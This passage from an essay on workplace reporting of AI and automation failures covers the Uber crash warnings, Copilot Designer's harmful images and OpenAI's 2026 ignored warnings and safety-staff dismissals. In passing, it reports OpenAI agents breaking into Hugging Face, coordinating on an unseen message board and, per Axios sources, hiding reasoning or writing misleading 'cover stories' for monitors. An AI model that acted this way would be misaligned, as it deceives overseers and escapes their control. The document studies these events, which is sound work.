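Uber says its internal safety review included the points from the email (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). An outside review also recommended changes, so nobody can tell how much the email contributed. The last row also falls short of what Miller asked for, because an employee who requests a suspension still needs someone else to agree.

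Five days was little time to reorganise a testing programme, but Uber could have paused all its road tests, as it did the day after the crash. It had 254 drivers for 40 cars in Tempe, so it could also have immediately put two drivers in each car and run fewer cars. If the risk of a fatal crash is proportional to the number of cars on the road, cutting the fleet by 85%, from 40 cars to six, would have cut the risk by 85% too. Miller's first request had come about four months earlier, which would have given Uber time to make every change in the table.

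### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

In late 2023 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, was testing Copilot Designer in his free time, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content*. Copilot Designer is Microsoft's image generator and uses OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. Jones found that it would produce images of demons about to eat an infant and Darth Vader standing next to mutilated children, Windows Central reports.

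He worried most about harmful content that nobody had asked for. According to WHDH, he said the tool sometimes added a sexually objectified woman to the scene when given the words "car accident". Microsoft could not blame the user for that result, as it could if someone had set out to trick the tool into producing gore.

A failure like this is easy to miss because it appears only some of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that one harmless request in a hundred produces an objectionable picture. A colleague who tries 20 requests has an 18% chance of seeing one, while someone who tries 300 has a 95% chance. The colleague might honestly think Jones was exaggerating.

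Jones took the problem to one recipient after another:

- **December 2023:** He reported it to Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. When OpenAI did not respond, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking its board to withdraw DALL-E 3. He says Microsoft's legal department told him to remove the letter, and he did.
- **January 2024:** He wrote to members of Congress.
- **February 2024:** He met Senate staff, according to Fortune (2024).
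- **March 6, 2024:** He wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, and to Microsoft's board. He posted the FTC letter on LinkedIn.

The referral to OpenAI concerns the third of the five steps, taking a failure as one's own job, but here between two companies. OpenAI had built the model and Microsoft had built the product, so each could regard the problem as the other's. Only OpenAI could retrain the model, but Microsoft could filter the pictures, withdraw the tool or change its age rating, and Jones asked it to do more than pass on a bug report. According to Kowatek's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*, the Android app was rated "E for Everyone" and Jones wanted it restricted to adults. He also asked the board for an independent review of how Microsoft handles reports of AI incidents.

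Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns in line with company policy and appreciated Jones's effort, O'Brien reports in *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*. Jones told the FTC that the company had "refused" to take the tool down despite repeated warnings, according to TechYes. The FTC confirmed receiving his letter and declined to comment further.

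Microsoft had added safeguards against pornographic deepfakes, fake images of real people, shortly before the March letters. Two days after the letters, CNBC, which had itself produced similar pictures with the tool, reported that Microsoft had begun blocking some of the prompts Jones had highlighted, though "car accident" still produced violent images. Microsoft may have been working on the blocks anyway, but the timing suggests that publicity achieved more in two days than Jones had in three months. Blocking particular words also does little about his main complaint, because people who type harmless words will still sometimes get harmful pictures.

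### Reporting without a view on catastrophe

Neither man needed to believe that AI might cause a catastrophe. Miller's case rested on damaged cars, and Jones's on pictures that anyone with the app could try to reproduce. They are therefore counterexamples to the idea that only people worried about catastrophic AI risk report model failures. But we can't tell from two cases how often people with other views report, so such worry may still make a difference.

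The two employees also can't serve as examples of dismissive staff. Neither appears to have said publicly what he thinks about catastrophic risk, and both clearly took seriously the harm they reported. Each also proposed specific remedies, which suggests he thought a report might help. In that respect both resemble the concerned engineer, except that their concern was with a product and not with AI as a whole.

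Miller did later call the industry's progress hype. In 2019 he said that other self-driving programmes were "spouting science fiction about things that are years away", according to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019). He also told an interviewer that the industry was "being really dishonest about where they're at", Streetsblog California (2019) reports. He thought the cars were more dangerous because they were worse than advertised. Another manager in Uber's unit later reasoned similarly, telling Uber's chief executive that the car struggled with simple routes and that "something has to be said before a disaster befalls us", according to Efrati. A staff survey that asked only whether AI is overhyped would group both managers with engineers who think the danger is imaginary.

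In 2019, Miller explained his motive by saying, "I want to make the road safer". He was then chief safety officer at Pronto, a company developing driver-assistance systems for trucks, and The Truth About Cars wondered how much of his criticism was a sales pitch. His 2018 email urging the unit to build "a culture rooted in safety" is better evidence, because he wrote it before the crash, to people inside Uber. Jones has said that he considers himself a whistleblower, and his letters show what he wanted from Microsoft. Anything more about either man's view of AI is inference.

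Both employees reported again after a weak response, which is probably unusual. In the experiments described earlier, people who repeatedly failed to influence a situation became less likely to speak up. Nobody seems to have measured how many employees at technology companies report a problem again after being ignored, and those who stop rarely appear in the news. We know about the driver who reported the near crash in November 2017 only because Miller mentioned the incident.

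Miller's circumstances may have made a second attempt easier. He was a manager, so he could write directly to the head of the unit, and he was about to leave, so Uber had little left to threaten him with. He may also have left because nobody had listened. Leaving can't explain Jones's persistence, though, because he still worked at Microsoft when he wrote to the FTC, about three months after he says its lawyers made him take down his first letter.

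## OpenAI in 2026: warnings to executives and the dismissal of three safety staff

Two OpenAI employees also emailed a warning to executives months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They said OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, either to gauge how advanced the models were or to keep them secure. The New York Times saw the emails and reported on them on September 29, 2026. According to the version The Straits Times republished, the two "were ignored".

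The executives responded to the employees' warnings by saying that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. 凤凰网's Chinese-language summary, *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), adds that, according to the employees, the company took no extra safety measures in response. The employees also said that staff had been raising concerns about testing for months, and that each time the company either did nothing or acted too slowly.

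OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and knew it had to improve its safety practices faster. He did not address the employees' main complaint. The problem was not a lack of channels, since the two emails had already reached people with the authority to change the tests.

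### What the emails add to the story of the break-in

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident had never heard of the agents' message board. The emails show that some executives had received a more general warning that the company might not see what its models were doing. Although it didn't report a model failure, the warning concerned the first of the five steps, because staff can't report a failure they have no chance to notice. In the invented example, cutting the concerned engineer's chance of noticing the log from 80% to 20% would lower the chance of a report from 32% to 8%.

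The gap that the two employees had complained about turned out to matter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that OpenAI later replayed the Hugging Face attack through its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours before the breach. However, OpenAI knew by then what to look for, and outsiders can't tell whether the two employees had asked for this kind of monitoring.

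The executives' answer is also better evidence of deadline pressure than anything in OpenAI's own account of the summer. It suggests what the on-call staff who let the test continue on June 27 might have expected to hear if they had asked to stop a run. But those staff made a separate decision, so the executives' answer doesn't show that a deadline influenced them.

Outsiders who reported security flaws to OpenAI had a similar experience, though unlike the two employees they gave their names. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. The company questioned their methods, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, disparaged the lengths they had gone to. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, reported a flaw that exposed users'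 private chats. According to ifeng (凤凰网), his report sat in the official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded promptly.

OpenAI eventually fixed the flaw Wardle reported, but he got that result through people he knew, after the official channel had failed. An employee without such contacts could make the same report, get no reply and conclude that reporting is pointless.

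OpenAI also gave its staff a reason to think it acts on safety warnings. On September 28, the day before the New York Times published its article, OpenAI announced that it would not release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns. This was a much larger response than the two employees got, but it followed a summer of break-ins and investigations, so it may reflect the pressure on OpenAI that month more than how the company treats an ordinary warning.

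### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak studied how to monitor a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. He was also the technical contact for METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour and worked on the same investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), the three had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

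Korbak, Wang and Balesni have put their beliefs about AI risk on record, which few of the other employees in these cases have done. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's safety committees published on October 8, they warned of "something truly catastrophic" if staff can no longer raise safety issues. They also made recommendations and urged former colleagues to keep holding the company to its mission. They are a clear example of the concerned attitude because they believe the risk is serious and that people inside OpenAI can reduce it.

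OpenAI responded the next day that it had dismissed them "after a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) has further statements from both sides.

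| Question | The three researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | It used a pretext to punish them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers | They mishandled sensitive information, each more than once |
| What did Korbak do? | He talked to METR, which was his job | No details published |
| What did Balesni do? | He worked with other companies on keeping models monitorable, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents | No details published |
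| What did Wang do? | She accidentally opened an executive's email, through access that IT had failed to remove, and told the executive within minutes | No details published |
| Were the rules clear? | OpenAI was still working out its policies during the Hugging Face investigation | Yes, the policies were clear |
| Does OpenAI punish people for raising concerns? | Yes, and staff who remain could be next | No |

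Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed all three or that Korbak dealt with METR as part of his job. Wang accepts that she opened the email. OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations, which include keeping models monitorable and placing outside auditors inside the company.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Balesni says he never shared the company's intellectual property, and OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. An employee could break a rule on handling information without sharing intellectual property. OpenAI's statements about METR are also compatible with Korbak's version. The company did not link the dismissals to METR in its reply to Fortune, but it told NPR that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator, which implies that some of it involved that work.

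Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reasons only orally and without specifics. A company may have good grounds for not publishing the details of a dismissal, especially if they involve secrets. Those grounds are weaker for withholding the details from Korbak, who presumably already knew whatever he allegedly shared.

### The Signal chats and the search for leaks

Later reports said that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information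 concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

Disappearing messages look bad, but many people use them routinely, and the three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Once the messages are gone, neither side can easily prove what was in them.

OpenAI was also looking for leaks. On September 1 The Information published an article on the technique behind the company's Astra model. The three say they were not its source and that it damaged their own work on getting companies to limit models that nobody can monitor. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A company that believes it has a spy may react harshly to a private chat, whatever the subject. If that happened here, OpenAI might have treated the three unfairly without meaning to punish anyone for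 raising safety concerns.

Most recently, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on October 29, with answers due by November 13. They asked what the three dismissed staff had shared and with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also pointed out that OpenAI had not mentioned the two employees' warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from Casar on August 31, Constantin reports.

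### Reporting inside and talking outside

The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the label doesn't fit the staff's own account very well. Korbak says he was helping an investigator whom OpenAI had invited, and Balesni says senior managers knew he was negotiating with other companies. If so, they were doing their jobs. OpenAI says they broke its rules on information. Even if they did, they may also have been exposing a danger, depending on what they shared.

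The emails to executives, unlike the outside contacts, were internal reports, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI dismissed the people who sent them. None of the reasons the three say they heard for their dismissal involves telling a manager about a model failure. The public record therefore contains no clear case of OpenAI dismissing someone for an internal report, though it does include an internal warning that changed nothing and outside contacts that may have led to dismissals.

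Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, wrote that California law protects employees who disclose information internally or to the government, but not those who disclose it to the press or private third parties. He doubts that it should protect those disclosures. He did not judge the dismissals, but by his reading the law would protect the two employees' emails to executives and not their conversations with reporters. An employee whose internal report is ignored can therefore still go to the government with legal protection, but not to a private third party such as METR.

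*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, takes the researchers' side more firmly. It points out that Sam Altman endorsed "employee-like access" for outside evaluators on September 12, and that less than three weeks later OpenAI dismissed people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators. The writers help AI whistleblowers speak out, so they have an interest in showing that whistleblowers need help. Their timeline is accurate, but it proves hypocrisy only if the three shared the kind of information OpenAI had promised to share. A company can give an auditor access to test records and still forbid its staff to discuss model designs in private chats.

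Fear of talking to outsiders could still affect how OpenAI deals with model failures. A well-informed employee could have told METR's investigators which of the many transcripts to read first. Even an evaluator with full access to the building will learn much less if the staff have decided it is safest not to talk.

### Whether the dismissals silenced anyone

A *chilling effect* occurs when people stay silent because they saw what happened to someone who spoke. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI talked about them, had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang went further, saying anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. OpenAI sent reporters an internal memo in which a research leader had written, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

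Neither statement is strong evidence. The three no longer work at OpenAI and have an interest in showing that it treated them badly, and the former colleagues who still talk to them are probably the most sympathetic ones. A company would offer a manager's assurance whether or not its staff were afraid. Wang said she had heard that staff were receiving vague rumours about the three, so someone inside was evidently still talking, but it takes less courage to tell a dismissed friend about office rumours than to tell a director that a model has misbehaved.

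There was a similar claim in 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI. He was also a critic of the company, and his claim was about publishing research, not reporting failures. By July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a public petition to slow the most advanced AI development, so any chill in 2024 did not permanently keep staff quiet about AI risk. But signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is much safer than reporting alone, and they all signed before the October dismissals.

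Counting internal reports before and after October 1 would not settle the question either. OpenAI spent that autumn reviewing months of agent activity and had alerted more than 100 outside organisations about it by early October. It was also specifying which behaviours staff must escalate. Both efforts should have increased reports even if many people had become more cautious. A better test would be to plant the same failure in logs at OpenAI and other AI companies and compare how often staff report it. An anonymous survey would be easier, but people might not answer honestly if they feared the company.

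Colleagues may also draw different lessons. Those who accept OpenAI's account will be more careful with documents and may report model failures as before, while those who accept the three staff members' account may avoid METR and perhaps avoid becoming known for raising problems. Many will be unsure, and they have the hardest time because they don't know which conduct the company objected to. If a rule forbids sharing model designs and nobody knows whether an agent's strange behaviour counts as part of the design, a careful employee won't discuss either. A precise explanation would have let people who had done nothing similar stop worrying.

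Wang's case could particularly discourage staff from reporting their own mistakes. By her account, she made a mistake, reported it herself within minutes and lost her job. The Uber driver who reported himself for taking a photo at a red light also lost his. In both cases the company had, or said it had, more serious grounds than the mistake the person reported, but colleagues may remember only that the person owned up and lost their job.

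### How treatment of reports can change attitudes

Attitudes may change how people report, and these events suggest that the response to reports also changes attitudes. When executives ignore warnings, staff have reason to expect less from the next one, which lowers perceived impact. Dismissals that seem connected with speaking up lower psychological safety. Suppose five engineers with a concerned attitude see the same log and decide independently whether to report it. The table uses the earlier invented figures and changes only the last two steps.

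| What the engineers have experienced | Expects it to help | Feels safe | Chance that each reports | Chance that at least one of five reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.7 | 0.9 | 32% | 85% |
| Executives ignored earlier warnings | 0.3 | 0.9 | 14% | 52% |
| The company dismissed colleagues who spoke up | 0.7 | 0.6 | 21% | 70% |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.6 | 9% | 38% |

The last row has the same figures as the overwhelmed engineer in the original example. These engineers started out concerned, and they may have learned nothing new about AI, only how their company treats people who raise problems. If a survey found that overwhelmed staff reported less, management could therefore have caused both the attitude and the lower reporting.

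In this example, ignored warnings do more damage than dismissals only because the drop invented for them is steeper. Sherf and colleagues offer a better reason to treat the two separately. They found that employees' sense of their own impact mostly predicts whether they speak up, while psychological safety mostly predicts whether they withhold what they know. A company that ignores reports should therefore expect fewer suggestions and warnings, while one that dismisses people for speaking up should expect staff to hide more of what they know.

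The fewer past reports people have seen, the faster they lose faith in reporting when new ones are ignored. Suppose an engineer judges the chance that a report will help by the share of past reports that did. A new employee who has seen two of three reports lead to action starts at 67%, and three ignored reports lower that to 33%. A veteran who has seen 20 of 30 reports lead to action also starts at 67%, but three ignored reports lower that only to 61%. OpenAI's two employees described months of concerns with little response, which is long enough to discourage a newcomer.

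People who stop reporting also stop finding out whether reports work. If the executives became much more responsive, an engineer who had given up wouldn't see it firsthand and would go on believing that nothing helps. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may have helped counter this, because every employee could see that a concern had changed something.

An ignored warning can also make people dismissive. An employee who hears that executives put the schedule ahead of better monitoring might assume the executives know something reassuring, and decide that the gap in monitoring can't be serious. That employee would then be less likely to judge the next log worth reporting, whereas feeling overwhelmed would not change that judgement.

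The evidence for this at AI companies is still indirect. The two experiments on failed attempts to speak up used artificial situations, and participants may have felt helpless only about the task in front of them. Staff can also lose faith in their managers without despairing about AI. An engineer might think that OpenAI's executives are hopeless but that regulators or another company could do better. That engineer will stop filing internal reports but will still be concerned about AI risk, and may report the next failure to someone outside the company.

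The two employees seem to have done something similar, since their complaints reached The New York Times after the executives had turned them down. Korbak, Balesni and Wang have also kept pressing their concerns in public. A week after their dismissal, they were sending recommendations to the committees that oversee safety at OpenAI, and Wang was urging the company's staff to take a stand. They had already lost their jobs, which their former colleagues were afraid of losing, so their persistence is weak evidence of how people who still work there reacted.

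## What AI lab staff believe about risk, and which of them speak out

Unlike Korbak, Wang and Balesni, most people who work at AI companies haven't published their views on AI risk, so outsiders have to infer what staff believe from a few surveys, open letters and anonymous interviews. These sources don't show how many staff are dismissive, overwhelmed or concerned, or how many model failures staff report internally.

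### What surveys have measured

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI researchers and engineers how far they agreed with nine statements. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that humans can control, and tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation, and tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

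The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Share of all respondents who agreed | Average in industry | Average among safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 2.93 | 1.86 |
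| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.71 | 4.71 |

The share of respondents who seem dismissive of AI risk depends heavily on the question. It is 43% for the statement that the risks are overstated, but 17% for the one about safety work. Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about the risks, at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with this and also that the risks are overstated. A company that identified dismissive staff only by whether they called the risks overstated would include these people.

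Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and about 10% replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics. Judging by the published percentages and averages, only 14 worked in industry, and they may not have worked at leading labs. People already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, in which case 43% is too low. The survey came out in February 2025, well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and opinions may have changed since.

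Respondents who knew less about AI safety research were more likely to hold the "tool" view. Of those unfamiliar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 41% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those familiar with it. This fits the earlier suggestion that people fail to recognise an event when they have nothing to compare it with. But people who already worry about AI may read more about safety, which would also explain the difference.

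Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, and their opinions barely changed. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

Anthropic has surveyed far more of its own staff, but about AI's future capabilities rather than its dangers. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. The staff sample would be about a quarter of the company, based on a LinkedIn count of 5,567 employees in late July cited in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

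Judging by these answers, few people at Anthropic seem to think AI is too stupid to be dangerous. Staff who dismiss the risk are more likely to believe that capable systems are under control, and they may forgive small errors as readily as people did in the Buffalo experiment.

A survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) deals more directly with reporting. It covers awareness of concerns that staff could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and where people can take them. The survey is open to employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI. It was still recruiting in June 2026, and AIWI has promised a report.

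The survey topics AIWI lists don't include beliefs about AI risk, so the results may show why staff stay silent but not whether staff who dismiss the risk stay silent more often. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, but elsewhere on the same page it says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, to catch impostors. Nervous employees who notice this contradiction might well decide not to take the survey.

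### The staff letters of 2024 and 2026

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, "A Right to Warn". Six stayed anonymous, The Hill reports. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", so they could report internally but doubted it would help. They asked the companies to stop banning criticism about risk. They also asked them to protect people who speak up from retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

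A much larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026. They warned of a real risk that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A copy of the list saved that day had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total reached 1,324 within days, according to Willison.

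The 13 people who signed in 2024 were criticising their employers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the 2026 letter, and Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, so its 1,324 signatures don't show that staff had become braver. Even with this support, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have feared their employer, and others abuse from strangers.

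Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed in October, was one of the signatories. Hundreds of her colleagues also signed, including several of the company's leaders, so her signature alone is unlikely to have singled her out.

thezvi quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. The last figure is probably too high, because some of the people listed under Google work elsewhere in the company, such as in its cloud business.

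The 90% of Anthropic's staff who didn't sign may still have been worried. Many may not have seen the letter on its first day, and others may dislike petitions or distrust the government. The organisers also seem to have focused on senior people, and xAI was conspicuously missing.

The signers also held a range of views, which the wording allowed by not committing them to a particular account of the risk. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic commented that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde of OpenAI was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future, and he worried that the world might not manage one quickly enough. His comment has some of the dread of the overwhelmed attitude, but he still thought that showing broad agreement was a valuable step.

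Signing a letter also differs from filing an internal report because signing takes a minute, happens once and doesn't require the signer to have seen a model fail. A recruiter and an account executive signed, and people in those jobs probably don't read many agent logs. Since fear prompts one-off actions more than repeated ones, worry might lead people to sign a letter more easily than to read logs carefully for months.

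The letter argues that competition stops any one company from slowing down alone. Staff who accept this may expect little from telling a manager about a failure, and some could even have signed because they had given up on internal reports. The signatories could therefore include some of the staff least likely to report a failure internally.

### What insiders told Axios

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article from November, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. It relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, some of them outside the two companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have about 16,000 employees combined, according to LinkedIn, so "many" is the sources' impression of their colleagues rather than a measured share.

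Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others doubted it and said companies should stop training new models. Several employees at leading AI companies felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Employees who believe that have reason to expect little from escalating a report, but those who spoke to Axios evidently thought talking to a journalist might help.

The companies' replies give staff some reason to rate their own impact higher. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. Neither said whether an employee's report had prompted the change.

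According to the sources, the most advanced internal models also sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, an engineer could read a log carefully and find nothing to report, however concerned they are about risk.

Other staff have spoken out by leaving. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI companies. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff who remained publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Someone might resign because they think a public warning will help or because they have lost hope of changing the company. Either way, the company loses a person who might have reported the next failure.

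Anthropic, which recently went public, also employs people with quite different priorities. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) refers in its headline to "true believers, Effective Altruists, and IPO hopefuls". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of its members worry about AI. These labels don't show how many people hold each view. An employee who mainly hopes to profit from company shares could also still report a dangerous bug, if only to protect the shares' value.

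### Thirty famous whistleblowers

Beri and Baker provide better data on people who spoke out. They studied 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, chosen at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that works with whistleblowers. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and news reports.

At least 26 of the 30 had a moral motive, at least ten had a grudge, and eight (27%) had a financial motive. Only four used a legal process that could have paid them, so the 27% doesn't show how many people would respond to rewards if more were available.

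At least 12 people doubted that anyone would act on their report, and at least eight of them must also have had a moral motive. A sense of duty may therefore lead some people to report even when they expect nothing to come of it.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Between 27% and 37% were harassed, 20–30% unjustly lost their jobs, and 13–23% received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% but helped those of 17–30%.

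Retaliation is probably less common among whistleblowers in general than among famous ones, because cases involving retaliation are more likely to make the news. If only 20% of all whistleblowers suffered retaliation, but those who did were six times as likely to become famous, then 60% of famous whistleblowers would have suffered it, which is within Beri and Baker's range. An AI company employee who knows about whistleblowing only from famous cases may therefore overestimate the danger, and could even become more nervous about making an ordinary internal report.

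The sample also can't show which motives make people speak out, because it has no comparison group of people who stayed silent. If 87% of silent colleagues also had moral objections, such objections would not predict who reports. Beri and Baker collected some information about colleagues who said nothing, but it was too sparse to release. A better study would match each whistleblower with a colleague who saw the same wrongdoing and kept quiet.

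Famous whistleblowers may also have more power than the typical engineer. Their average age was 45, and about 80% of the insiders among them were mid-level employees or executives. A junior tester might find it harder to get a manager's attention, or never see enough to recognise a problem.

### Who leaves no record

People who warn the public about AI mostly think that it is dangerous and that a warning might help. Those who think the risk is hype, or that nothing will help, have little reason to write an open letter. There are exceptions, such as Shane Jones, who complained about images generated by one product. But a study based on public statements would mostly miss these two groups, whose reporting is in question.

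Suppose a lab has 10,000 staff, 40% of them concerned, and each employee sees one model failure in a year. In the table, 0.2% of dismissive staff, 1% of overwhelmed staff and 4% of concerned staff speak publicly about AI risk. The third row uses the invented reporting rates from the original example, which are 7% for dismissive staff, 9% for overwhelmed staff and 32% for concerned staff. In the last row, every group reports 32% of the failures it sees, whatever its members think of AI.

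| | Dismissive | Overwhelmed | Concerned | Concerned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4,500 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 40% |
| People who speak publicly | 9 | 15 | 160 | 87% |
| Internal reports if attitude matters | 315 | 135 | 1,280 | 74% |
| Internal reports if attitude makes no difference | 1,440 | 480 | 1,280 | 40% |

An outsider would see the same 184 public speakers in either case. Knowing that most of them were concerned about AI risk, the outsider still couldn't tell whether their colleagues who dismissed the risk had filed 315 internal reports or 1,440. Only the company has the reports, and it would also need to know what the staff who filed them believed in order to compare reporting with attitudes.

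### Whether a worrier's report counts for less

An employee's attitude toward AI risk could also affect what happens to a report after they file it. A manager might dismiss a warning from a colleague who is always worried but take it seriously from a known sceptic. Field notes that online arguments about AI risk have become tribal, with people calling one another "doomer" or "accelerationist". None of the surveys or cases described here tested whether such labels affect how managers treat a report.

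A manager could have a sensible reason to treat the two colleagues differently. Suppose both read the same 100 logs, ten of which show a serious failure. The worried engineer reports nine of those ten and 45 harmless logs, so one report in six is serious. The sceptic reports four of the ten and four harmless logs, so half are serious. Each of the sceptic's reports therefore deserves more attention, but a manager who read only those would miss six serious failures, compared with one if they read only the worried engineer's.

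It is better to judge engineers by their record of past reports than by their opinion of AI, because an engineer who worries about risk can be selective about what they report, and a sceptic may complain about every bug. A manager who has kept earlier reports can check how many were correct.

The closest thing to evidence is Field's reading experiment, which varied the text but not the person delivering it. The texts included one by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who is worried about advanced AI, and a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Participants found Russell's the most convincing, though the differences weren't statistically significant. So someone known to worry about AI can still be credible, at least if they are as established as Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook.

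The manager's own attitude may matter as much as the reporter's. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the 2026 letter, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Although he was talking about competitors rather than his own staff's reports, a Meta employee might reasonably decide to describe a failure as a software fault, as in the sceptic's ticket about a wrong permission, and leave out what it could mean for more powerful models.

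A reporter's reputation should matter most when the evidence is only an impression, as it was for the OpenAI testers.

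## Companies that use AI: what employees report and what they keep quiet

Most people who see an AI system fail are using a chatbot or an agent in an ordinary job outside the AI labs. Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company asks an AI tool to summarise a customer's policy, and the summary includes a flood damage exclusion that isn't in the policy. She sends the customer a letter based on the summary and discovers the error that afternoon. She could correct the letter and say nothing, or she could tell someone who can warn the other claims handlers.

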